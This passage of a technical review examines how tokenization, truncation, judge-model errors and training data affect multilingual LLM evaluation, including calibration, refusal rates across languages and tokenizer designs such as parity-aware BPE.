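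Part of the gap in AUROC may arise because the questions are harder for the models in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. Neither comparison can separate the effect of poor confidence estimates from the effect of harder questions.

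Confidence thresholds in commercial services show a similar pattern. For *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests in 51 languages to three companies' interfaces, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list. Even among requests that an interface classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed a threshold of 0.9 more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Coverage, the share of requests handled automatically, was also higher in English when each language had its own threshold fitted to the same 5% error rate.

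Averaging over split tokens is unlikely to cause this gap because it would narrow it. Averaging raises confidence, so it would let more answers through in languages whose characters the tokenizer splits. If any of the interfaces average this way, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covers over 100 languages and eight model families, and reports expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama 3 this was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. The study attributes the problem to the final layer, which was shaped by training mostly on English, and reports that slightly earlier layers gave a better signal. The gap also appeared when models wrote their own answers. Splitting characters into byte tokens could affect scores in that setting, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

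An evaluator can avoid token probabilities by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many agree. Grimbly used ten samples per question as one of three confidence signals. This method takes more computation, and the evaluator needs to normalize the Unicode in written answers before comparing them.

### Do non-Latin scripts cause more missing answers?

Two benchmarks found more missing or unclear answers in certain non-Latin scripts, but neither shows that tokenization was the reason.

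*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025) tested models that accept images on 20,911 multiple-choice exam questions in 18 languages. Its "format error" rate combines refusals with responses that contain no choice or an invalid one. These errors were concentrated in non-Latin scripts and in languages with less training data. The study listed tokenization, too little training text and difficulty relating images to text as likely causes, but did not test them.

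The study's results suggest that images caused invalid answers for at least one model. All 1,000 Telugu questions require an image, and Pangea-7B failed to give a valid answer to 452 of them. Averaged over languages, its format error rate was 13.52% on questions with images and 0.03% on text-only questions. The text-only questions include Hindi, Bengali, Persian and Arabic, so non-Latin text by itself hardly ever prevented this model from giving a valid answer. Without text-only questions in Telugu, it is unclear whether Telugu text caused additional errors.

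Truncation may also have caused some of the commercial models' format errors. These models had to reason step by step before answering, with a cap of 1,024 tokens, so a response cut off during the reasoning would count as one. Whether these errors are counted also changes how the models compare. GPT-4o scored 4.6 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet over all questions, but only 1.8 points below it when Salazar and colleagues excluded invalid answers.

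*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Ambiguous and refusal labels were especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

To check whether tokenization explained the differences, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts through the tokenizers of two other models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. They found no unknown tokens, so those two tokenizers can represent all 12 languages. The result is weak evidence about the ten tested models, which have their own tokenizers. Unknown tokens are also the wrong thing to count, because a byte-level tokenizer never produces any, even if it splits every letter. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude only that missing characters are unlikely to explain the differences, and they acknowledge that the tokenizers may still differ in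 how finely they split the text.

Truncation is a more plausible explanation. Every response had a cap of 200 tokens, and the definition of "ambiguous" includes incomplete answers. In one published example, the judge labeled a Kannada response "ambiguous" because it began to address the question but was incomplete.

The cap would have been especially tight in Odia. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and more than four times as many for Hindi. At that ratio, 200 tokens of Odia hold about as much as 20 tokens of English, or roughly one sentence. IndicSafe tested an older Qwen model, whose ratio may differ. In Odia, 53.8% of that model's answers were ambiguous, the highest rate in the study, and five of the ten highest rates were in Odia. A weak command of Odia could produce the same pattern. Only the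 recorded reasons for stopping, or a rerun with a higher cap, could show how much of it is due to truncation.

The refusal counts in IndicSafe have another weakness, because the judge's instructions define "safe" to include an appropriate refusal but also provide a separate label for clear refusals. The judge could therefore give the same response either label.

### Refusal gaps within the Latin script

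*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, uses a stricter definition: it counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. Of the 400 open-ended questions in each language, GPT-4o refused eight in Zulu, six in Swahili, one each in Thai and Chinese, and none in the other five.

Zulu and Swahili use the Latin alphabet, so most of these refusals must have a cause other than character splitting, such as a lack of training text or the provider's policies. The result does not show that splitting is harmless, because GPT-4o's tokenizer is fairly efficient for Chinese and the benchmark includes no language, such as Amharic or Shan, whose script the tokenizer handles badly.

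Refusals were also a small part of the failures. In the benchmark's broader test of ten models, 30.9% of the Zulu responses were in the wrong language or mixed languages, which a refusal rate of 2% would not reflect.

The gap can be much larger when the requests are harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals of 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, which also uses the Latin alphabet:

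| Model | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% |

The Somali figures show that refusal rates can differ by more than 90 points between two languages in the same script. We cannot tell from these figures alone how often the models gave harmful help, because a response that is not a refusal may still be unusable.

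In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hateful language, a harmless task that models sometimes refuse. In English and five other languages, the refused posts were about as long in tokens as the posts in the full datasets. The refused posts tended to be more toxic, and those in English disproportionately targeted nationality, religion and political ideology.

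Length therefore did not explain which posts a model refused within a language. The test does not address differences between scripts, which would require comparing the same posts across languages. The datasets came from different sources, and two posts with the same number of tokens may contain very different numbers of split characters. This makes the comparison across languages weak, but the refusal rates show no clear pattern by script. Spanish had the highest rate, at over 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and Chinese had the lowest, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

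No study seems to have isolated character splitting as a cause of refusals or abstentions. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) offers the nearest evidence, though on a different task, matching names written in different scripts, including Marathi names in Devanagari. Switching a name to Latin letters helped models more when the Devanagari form took many extra tokens. The average benefit was about two-thirds larger in the quarter of names with the highest ratio of Devanagari to Latin tokens than in the quarter with the lowest.

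But reducing the token count did not reliably help. Automatic conversion to Latin letters usually lowered performance, while the Latin spelling that people actually use improved it. Two models that split Devanagari about half as much as a third model had gaps of similar size. This suggests that familiarity with the written form matters more than the token count, at least for names. The study notes that token counts may not capture all of a tokenizer's effects on the model's internal processing.

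### Labelling responses

Refusal, compliance and unusable, the labels used by Garg and colleagues, are a good starting point for safety tests. A test in which a model may say it does not know also needs a label for abstention. Responses in which a model declines because it cannot understand or write the language are worth recording separately, since they reflect ability more than safety.

Truncation and damaged characters should each have a separate field, with truncation filled in from the software's record of why the response stopped. A truncated response can have any of the labels. For example, it may already contain substantive help, or it may stop before anyone can tell what the model was going to do.

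A judge model usually assigns the labels, and its accuracy can vary by language. Researchers often report agreement with human reviewers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two of the studies checked their judges against people in some of the same languages:

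| Language | Garg and colleagues | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Kannada | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Bengali | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Tamil | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Telugu | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the studies used different labels and judges. Reviewers in the first study could also see the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which probably raised agreement.

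The Telugu figure of 0.56 shows why a single number is not enough. The native speaker disagreed with 68 of the judge's 320 labels, and in every case the judge had labelled as a refusal a response that the speaker considered compliance. All the errors therefore inflated the refusal rate. Four of the sixteen prompts accounted for 46 of them, so the problem may be how the judge handled a few requests rather than how it handles Telugu in general.

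A second judge model, GPT-6 Luna, did not reveal the problem. Its agreement with the first judge was 0.88 in Telugu, about the same as in the other languages. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement cannot replace a check by a native speaker.

With the plainest introduction, Gemma 3 27B refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in Telugu and 71.9% in English, though judge errors may account for part of that difference. The rate in Kannada was even higher, at 93.0%, and there the reviewer mostly agreed with the judge, so the model probably does refuse more often in at least one of these languages than in English.

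Good agreement between a judge and humans in one language does not guarantee it in another. *HealMed* examined a different kind of task, comparing a judge's quality scores for medical answers with those of experts. The concordance coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. The judge scored the Japanese answers 0.76 points lower than the experts did on a five-point scale. These figures are rough because there were only 45 answers per language. Im and colleagues report a single overall kappa of 0.74 between their judge and human consensus, which could hide differences of this size between languages.

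If the errors are measured well enough, an evaluator can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of true refusals that the judge recognizes and *f* the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. Then

true refusal rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge recognizes every refusal (*s* = 1) but also labels 15% of the other responses as refusals (*f* = 0.15). A true refusal rate of 20% then appears as 32%, which the formula corrects: (0.32 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.20. To estimate *s* and *f*, native speakers must label a sample of responses in each language without seeing the judge's decisions. The sample should contain many different prompts, since the judge and the speakers may disagree in the same way on all twenty responses to one prompt.

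The published results should give the total number of prompts, the number of responses with each label, and the number truncated within each label, so that readers can calculate rates however they choose to treat truncated answers. For abstentions, the results should give the coverage and the error rate among answered questions for each language, and the formula for the confidence score. A threshold of 0.5 means little unless readers know whether the software multiplied or averaged the token probabilities.

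## Telling a measurement error from a real weakness

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of exam questions correctly in English and 50% of their Hindi translations. Part of the 30-point gap may be measurement error, because the scorer rejects correct Hindi answers or a token limit cuts them off. Part may also be a real weakness, because the tokenizer splits Hindi so finely that the model handles it badly, the model was trained on too little Hindi text, or Hindi is harder to learn. Faulty translations can also lower the score, regardless of the model's ability.

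No single test separates all these causes, but five designs can each separate some of them:

| Design | What changes | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same answers by another rule | Only the scoring | Why the remaining answers are wrong |
| Raise the limits and run again | The room for input and output | Why the model fails when it has enough room |
| Write the same text in two scripts | The script and the tokens | How much text the model learned from in each script |
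| Train matched models with different tokenizers | The tokenizer | Which of its properties matters, and whether larger models behave the same way |
| Regress scores on token premiums | Nothing, since it uses existing scores | The effect of anything else that differs between languages |

### Scoring the same answers again

The evaluator rescores the saved answers in both languages with a second rule, which might, for example, normalize Unicode and accept technical terms in either script. If the English score rises from 80% to 81% and the Hindi score from 50% to 56%, the gap falls from 30 points to 25, so the first rule caused 5 of the original 30 points.

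Both scoring rules are applied to the same answers, so random variation between runs can't explain a difference in score. On a test of 500 questions, a six-point rise might mean that the new rule marks 34 more answers correct and 4 previously correct answers wrong. A Hindi speaker can read all 38 and judge which rule scored each one correctly.

If a second scoring rule produces the same scores, the scoring may still be at fault, since two rules can share a mistake. For example, both may be designed to extract a final answer from a response that stopped before giving one.

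Scoring errors can also hide a gap. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU in English, French and 16 African languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 63% on elementary mathematics in English, compared with 95% for GPT-4o and 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its average in the African languages was 59%, which gave it the smallest gap of any model in that subject. Such a strong model is unlikely to have failed more than a third of these questions in English, so the scoring probably missed some correct answers. Rescoring the saved responses would show whether it did.

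### Raising the limits and running again

Next, the evaluator raises the limits on input, reasoning and output and runs both languages again. In the Hindi example, the results might be:

| | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Second scoring rule | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Second scoring rule and higher limits | 82% | 68% | 14 points |

Measurement errors caused 16 of the original 30 points. The order of the two corrections can affect how many of those 16 points each one accounts for, because an answer may need both before it counts as right. The order does not affect the 14 points that remain.

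The second run produces new answers, so some of the change in scores may be due to chance. Repeating the test under the original limits shows how much the scores vary when the limits stay the same.

Raising the token limits does not reduce the number of tokens in the Hindi text. If having so many tokens makes the model worse at Hindi, that loss is part of the remaining 14 points. Some models also fail for reasons unrelated to the limits, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Thai.

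### Checking the translated questions

The remaining gap reflects the model's ability only if the Hindi questions are sound. A translator may have left out a detail, or two answer options may have become synonyms. Native speakers can find such faults by answering the questions themselves.

Reviewers should not know which questions the model got wrong. If they review only those questions and the evaluator deletes the faulty ones, the score can only rise. The evaluator should also delete each faulty question from the English test, so that both tests cover the same questions.

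Comparing several models helps find suspicious questions. If models with very different tokenizers all solve a question in English but fail it in Hindi, a bad translation is a more likely cause than the way one tokenizer splits the text. The question might also require knowledge that all the models lack in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker still has to check it.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters. An evaluator can convert a test from one script to the other without changing its wording or grammar, so a difference in scores can't come from the translation or the language.

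Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, used this design with two older models, Google's mBERT and Meta's XLM-R. Both are masked models, which predict hidden tokens from the text on either side. The results were:

| | Script with fewer tokens | Script with more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 2.10–2.35 | 6.73–6.85 |
| Bits per character, mBERT | 8.06 | 9.65 |
| Bits per character, XLM-R | 12.19 | 17.94 |
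| Sentences processed per second | 3.8 | 0.23 |

Dixit and Dixit conclude that tokenization is the main cause of both the slower processing and the worse predictions. Longer sequences take more computation, but they do not fully explain the slowdown. The token counts differ by a factor of 2.9 to 3.3, so even if computation grew with the square of the length, processing would be 8 to 11 times slower, not the 16.5 times that was measured.

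The evidence about predictions is weaker. To test their conversion, Dixit and Dixit converted sentences to the other script and back, and found about 31 errors per 100 characters. They take this as a sign that conversion errors don't explain the results, but garbled text is harder to predict in any script. The bits per character are also suspiciously high in both scripts. The older models that Cotterell and colleagues trained on parliamentary debates averaged only about 0.85 bits per English character.

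The biggest problem is that the models may have trained on much more text in one script than in the other. Dixit and Dixit do not name the language or the scripts, and they do not report how much training text was in each script. If one script is rare in the training text, the tokenizer has few merges for it and the model has few examples to learn from. That script would then have more tokens and worse predictions even if the extra tokens did no harm. *Same Entity, Different Script* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since it found that models benefited from the Latin spellings that people actually use but not from automatic conversion.

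An experimenter can equalize exposure by training a new model on the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin script. Matching the amounts by bytes instead would give the model fewer Cyrillic sentences, because Serbian takes more bytes in Cyrillic. Even with the same sentences, the Latin version has an advantage if the model also learns English. Shani and colleagues point out that a language benefits from sharing a script with languages that have a lot of training text, because it can share tokens with them.

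### Matched models with different tokenizers

The most direct test is to train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Within one language, every model then gets identical test text, so neither the translation nor the language can explain a difference between models.

In the largest study of this kind, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models. For the main comparison, they trained one model with 1.27 billion parameters for each of 54 tokenizers, nearly all with about 128,000 entries. The training text covered 31 languages in 11 writing systems, as well as mathematics and code. English made up 36.9% of it, Russian 18.1% and Tamil less than 0.1%. They measured bits per byte for each language on FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES. They also trained several models with the same tokenizer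 from different random starting points, to see how much scores vary by chance.

Tokenizer choice changed the score by more than chance would explain in all 31 languages. The effect was generally larger in languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.52). No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 ranked first in at least one.

Differences between languages made up 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte. Dividing by bytes is enough to create large differences, since an average sentence in the test takes 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali. The 99.4% figure therefore doesn't show that tokenizers hardly matter, because their effect is visible only when comparing tokenizers on the same language.

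The study also provides the closest thing to direct evidence about character splitting. Within a language, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of characters split was associated with about 0.011 more bits per byte, roughly five times the variation due to chance. It was also associated with accuracy 0.7 points lower on a grammar test and 0.3 points lower on a test of logical inference. The association with bits per byte remained after the researchers adjusted for how much text each model was trained on.

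This is still a correlation, because tokenizers that split more characters also differ in other ways. The accuracy differences are far too small to explain a 14-point gap. However, the 31 languages do not include Shan or Amharic, where splitting could lower accuracy more.

Even matched models do not learn from equal amounts of text. Meister and colleagues trained most models on the same number of tokens, so a model saw less Tamil text if its tokenizer split Tamil more finely. For every language, leaving it out of the tokenizer's training text made the model's predictions in that language worse, but the model also typically saw 18% less text in it. Part of the decline may therefore come from training on less data. Training on equal amounts of text would remove this difference, but the model whose tokenizer produced more tokens would get more training steps.

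Another of their experiments shows that a model can predict text worse even when the text takes fewer tokens. They trained a tokenizer mostly on the languages that were rarest in the model's training text. Tamil then took 38% as many tokens as before, but its bits per byte rose by 0.267, more than in any other language. The increase was about half as large (0.139) when the model never saw the same document twice. Longer tokens each occur in fewer contexts. The researchers suspect that the model memorized those contexts instead of learning how to use the tokens in general, but they did not isolate this cause.

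### Why a new tokenizer changes several things at once

H and De Nardi (2026), in *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail*, found a much larger effect. They compared BPE with OSPE, which treats written syllables as its smallest units (*Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts*, 2026). They tested both methods on polarity detection, a text-classification task, in Hindi, Nepali, Urdu, Arabic and English, using the same model design, data and training. In Nepali, BPE scored up to 27 points lower than OSPE on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that weights every class equally.

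English scores hardly changed, but English kept BPE throughout, so it is not a useful control. The 27-point drop is also the largest reported, and training with BPE was unstable. A single failed run can greatly affect such a comparison. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) describes one that would have produced a false difference of 13.5 points if included.

Antall and Saha also show that one comparison with BPE is not enough to determine why a new tokenizer is better. They studied Amharic, where most words combine a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels. Each Amharic letter combines a consonant with a vowel, so related words may not share any sequence of letters. Their tokenizer gives each root its own token. They trained small models to find names and dates in news articles and scored them on F1, which combines the share of answers that are correct with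 the share of names and dates found.

The new tokenizer groups related words, but it also cuts words into more tokens than BPE does. To separate the two effects, Antall and Saha trained a control tokenizer that made the same cuts but assigned roots to words at random. They ran the experiment twice, with different code and different ways of finding roots:

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
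|---|---|---|
| Random roots against BPE (effect of finer cuts) | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots against random roots (effect of grouping words) | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Real roots against BPE (total) | +9.11 | +1.25 |

Grouping related words helped by nearly the same amount in both experiments. In the second, cutting the text more finely caused a loss that almost cancelled this gain, so a simple comparison with BPE would have shown no clear benefit.

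A third factor is how the model labels a word that consists of several tokens. When the first experiment used only the model's internal representation of each word's first token, all the root-based tokenizers scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below BPE. When it averaged the representations of all the word's tokens, they scored 7.1 to 9.1 points above BPE. In two larger models pretrained on a lot of text, this choice changed scores by less than a point.

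Splitting words into more tokens does not always lower scores. With ordinary BPE, Amharic improved by 7.7 points when its words took about twice as many tokens, while Hausa, which uses the Latin alphabet, lost up to 10.7 points as its token count rose. These models had only one to two million parameters and learned the task from fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the numbers may not apply to large models. But the results show that the 27-point drop in Nepali could have several causes, including the number of tokens and how the model combines them.

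### Six tokenizers at two model sizes

*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tokenizer effects persist in larger models. The researchers trained models of about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters with six existing tokenizers. They trained all the models first on the same mostly English text, then to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese.

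On English multiple-choice tests and summaries, the ranking of the tokenizers in small models did not predict their ranking in large ones (rank correlations of 0.33 and −0.07). In translation it did (0.87). These are the average translation scores on MetricX, an automatic measure of errors on which lower is better:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
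| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

The small model with the multilingual Aya 23 tokenizer did better than the large model with GPT-2's tokenizer. Part of this advantage may come from the extra parameters that a larger vocabulary adds. The small Aya 23 model had 566 million parameters and the small Phi-3-mini model had 337 million. But the Phi-3-mini tokenizer came second with the fewest parameters, so model size is not the whole explanation. Phi-3-mini ranked first in Czech, German and Russian, so Aya 23's lead in the average came from Chinese.

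Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The models also learned these languages mainly from the translation data. A model with a lot of Russian or Chinese in its original training text might depend less on the tokenizer.

### Regressing scores on token counts

Few evaluators can afford to train matched models. A cheaper approach is to test whether existing scores are lower in languages that need more tokens for the same text. However, languages with little training text tend to have both higher token counts and lower scores, so this correlation alone does not show that tokenization lowers the scores.

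Let *y* be the score in a language, *p* its token premium and *d* the base-10 logarithm of the amount of training text. Suppose that

*y* = α + β*p* + γ*d* + error

Here β is the effect of the token premium. If the evaluator leaves out *d*, the estimated slope is β + γδ, where δ is the average change in *d* when *p* rises by one. Suppose the premium has no effect (β = 0), ten times as much text adds 10 points (γ = 10), and languages with a premium one unit higher have a tenth as much text (δ = −1). The estimated slope is then −10 points, all of it due to the difference in the amount of text.

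Lundin and colleagues ran this kind of regression on AfriMMLU, with tokens per word in place of the premium, for ten models and five subjects. All 50 slopes were negative. Twenty-four were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each additional token per word. The regressions did not control for training text, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes probably reflect its influence as well as that of tokenization.

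They are also weak evidence about character splitting, because nearly all the African languages in AfriMMLU use the Latin alphabet. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted between 1.2 and 4 tokens per word in Latin-script languages, but 6 to 10 under most tokenizers in Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script. The steepest line that Lundin and colleagues fitted, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, predicts an accuracy of 0.953 − 0.185 × tokens per word. At six tokens per word, it predicts an impossible accuracy of −16%.

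One of the 12 remaining slopes is for Aya 23 on mathematics, where it averaged 25.8% in the African languages, about the same as guessing. The published statistics are also consistent with 17 languages per regression, although the study describes 16. If the extra language is English or French, it could account for much of this slope, since Aya scored 42% in English and 35% in French.

Companies rarely publish the amount of training text for each language, so the regression usually can't include it directly. The amount of text on the web can serve as a substitute, but errors in it leave some of the bias in place. A high premium and little training text also nearly always occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the premium and the amount of text have a correlation of −0.9, the standard error of the token effect is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

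DeepSeek's V3 and R1 use the same tokenizer, but R1 was trained to reason at length before it answers. In tests by Lundin and colleagues, V3 scored 88.4% in English and averaged 54.0% in the African languages, while R1 scored 90.0% and 67.1%. The gap between English and the African languages was therefore about a third smaller for R1, even though the tokenizer was the same. This does not prove that the tokenizer was harmless, because longer reasoning may help a model overcome poorly split text.

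A better regression includes several tokenizers and gives each language its own baseline:

score = baseline of the language + β × token count + error

The baseline accounts for the translation, the script and the difficulty of the language. It accounts for training data only if all the models were trained on the same text. Meister and colleagues came close to meeting this condition by training nearly identical models themselves. Commercial models do not meet it because each company uses different data.

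### The language, the data or the design?

In their survey, Shani and colleagues attribute performance gaps between languages to three mechanisms and conclude that the gaps rarely arise because some languages are harder to model. First, very different languages can interfere with one another when they share a model's parameters. Second, tokenizers and encodings make some texts longer without adding meaning. Third, developers often measure training data in tokens or bytes, which conceals how little content some languages receive.

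Shani and colleagues' best example is languages with many word endings. Several early studies found that models had more trouble predicting text in these languages. Later work narrowed the gap by splitting words at meaningful boundaries, and in 2025 Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen found that a language's type of word structure did not reliably predict performance. Shani and colleagues infer that the same grammatical feature can seem to hurt performance with one tokenizer or amount of training data and seem almost harmless with another.

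However, the survey combines studies that differ in how well they can identify causes. It cites the African regressions as evidence for the effect of tokenization, although they cannot separate that effect from the effect of training data. It also treats the allocation of training data as a design choice. A developer can choose to use more of the available Tamil text, but many smaller languages have little text available, a shortage that no developer can quickly fix.

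There is good evidence that training data limits how much a better tokenizer can help. Tokens for a language are of little use to a model that has hardly seen them in training. Meister and colleagues tested four tokenizers trained on many more languages than the models were. In 183 languages absent from the models' training data, predictions were on average 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte worse than with matching tokenizers that covered fewer languages.

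Training data may not always matter more than the tokenizer. In one experiment, increasing the amount of Tamil in a model's training text by a factor of roughly 2.6, without changing the tokenizer, improved results on Tamil by 0.052 bits per byte. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text worsened results by an average of 0.033 bits per byte in the ten languages with the least data. The two effects are of similar size, although the second includes some loss from seeing less text.

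Meister and colleagues tested whether script or the amount of data better explains why some languages are more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Using a non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation between languages, and the amount of data explained 8%. Neither result was stable when the analysis accounted for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. The two explanations overlap too much to separate with only 31 languages. For example, Tamil, Bengali, Hebrew and Hindi, four of the five languages that the researchers sampled least for training, use non-Latin scripts.

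## Changing the tokenizer or the model's input units

Evaluators can correct for unequal token counts after a test, but developers can also reduce them at the source, by changing how the model reads text. The main proposals help with different problems:

| Change | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose merges that even out token counts (parity-aware BPE) | Unequal room under a token limit | Splitting of rare characters |
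| Add whole-character tokens to a trained model | Splitting in the prompt | Words cut into single letters |
| Give characters more even starting codes (SCRIPT-BPE, MYTE, UTF-8/UTF-16 routing) | The extra merges that multi-byte letters need | Too few vocabulary entries for small languages |
| Read single bytes | Dependence on a learned vocabulary | Unequal numbers of bytes for the same content |

### Parity-aware BPE

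Ordinary BPE merges the pair that is most frequent in the whole training text, so most merges go to the languages with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2026), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed only how the algorithm chooses the pair. Their version needs training text labelled by language and a small parallel corpus. For each merge, it goes through four steps:

1. Tokenize the parallel corpus with the merges learned so far, and find the language that takes the most tokens.
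2. Count adjacent pairs in that language's training text only.
3. Merge the most frequent of these pairs into a new vocabulary entry.
4. Apply the merge to the text of all languages.

In this invented example, the numbers are tokens for the same content, starting from single bytes:

| | English | Greek | Hindi | Marathi | Next merge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 210 | 250 | 260 | Marathi |
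| After merging E0 + A4 | 100 | 210 | 200 | 205 | Greek |
| After merging CE + B1 (the letter α) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 205 | Marathi |
| After merging E0 + A5 | 100 | 200 | 180 | 185 | Greek |

Hindi improves twice without being chosen because it shares the Devanagari script with Marathi. English gets no merge of its own until the other languages have caught up. After training, the tokenizer encodes new text the same way an ordinary BPE tokenizer does.

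A language can remain the worst compressed however many merges it receives, for example because no token may cross a space. One variant limits how often the algorithm can choose the same language, to about 7 of every 100 merges when there are 30 languages. Another uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges. A third replaces the parallel corpus with a target for each language, based on how many bytes that language usually needs.

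With 30 languages and 128,000 vocabulary entries, the results on FLORES+ were:

| Tokenizer | Gini coefficient | Average tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.064 | 36.4 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 0.007 | 36.2 |
| Parity-aware for the second half only | 0.015 | 36.0 |
| Parity-aware with targets instead of parallel text | 0.040 | 37.0 |

Parity-aware BPE reduced inequality by 89% and hardly changed the average number of tokens. But this average gives every language equal weight, so a drop in tokens for small languages can offset a rise for English. Real training text is mostly English. *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which about 90% of the sentences were English. Parity-aware BPE split this text into 82 billion tokens, 14% more than the 72 billion from ordinary BPE.

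Foroutan and colleagues also trained models with three billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering 22 languages. Models using the half-and-half tokenizer scored higher than those using ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower in 6, but most differences were smaller than the standard error. The test could hardly have detected a benefit because many scores were close to guessing. In Tamil, for example, the models scored 31.3% and 32.3%, where guessing would give 31.3%.

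If a tokenizer used the same number of tokens for the same content in every language, a given token limit would allow roughly the same amount of content in each. Token counts would also stop distorting perplexity comparisons, because dividing two languages' total surprisal by the same number does not change which is lower.

This balance does not extend to individual answers. One Hindi option can still contain rarer letters than another, so scoring rules and confidence thresholds that average over tokens remain unreliable. The balance also holds only for the languages and kind of text in the parallel corpus. Foroutan and colleagues suspect that differences between FLORES+ and web text explain the weaker result with targets. Evaluators should therefore still count tokens on the benchmark itself.

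### Adding missing characters to a trained model

Parity-aware BPE requires training a new model. Churchill and Skiena tried to repair an existing one instead. They added a token to the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for each character its vocabulary lacked, without further training.

Each new token needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it as input to the model. Churchill and Skiena tried several ways to derive one from the character's old tokens, some of which first ran those tokens through part of the model. The simplest method, taking the mean of the old tokens' embeddings, worked best on average.

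They then ran FLORES sentences through the model with the old and the new tokens and compared its final internal representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.98 for Traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.76 for Shan, 0.73 for Tamil and 0.62 for Amharic. A method that used the output of the model's first layer raised Amharic's score to 0.77 but lowered the scores of most other languages.

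These figures don't show whether the model still answers questions correctly. Churchill and Skiena point out that a model representing all sentences almost identically would score close to 1 whatever effect the new tokens had.

The method adds single characters to the vocabulary, so a text needs at most one token per code point. The opening word of the *Rigveda* would take nine tokens instead of the twelve it takes under cl100k_base. It would not take fewer than nine, because the tokenizer would still lack tokens for longer pieces of Hindi words.

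When the model generates text, the new tokens cause a problem that Churchill and Skiena call vote-splitting. The old pieces are still in the vocabulary, so the model divides a character's probability between them and the new token. Suppose it gives अ a total probability of 0.40, with 0.22 on the old pieces and 0.18 on the new token. Another character with a single token and a probability of 0.30 would then rank first, although अ is more likely.

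Likelihood scores would also become less accurate. Software that scores only the tokenizer's own split would give അ a probability of 0.18, or 2.5 bits, when the true figure is 1.3 bits. Chirkova and colleagues found that ignoring alternative tokenizations caused an error of about 1% or less for ordinary models in the languages they tested. The error could be much larger for a model with added tokens, but nobody seems to have measured it.

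Among other solutions, Churchill and Skiena suggest using the new tokens only for input. Prompts would then take fewer tokens, leaving more room for documents and worked examples. The change would not affect output caps, broken characters or the scoring of answers.

### More even codes for characters

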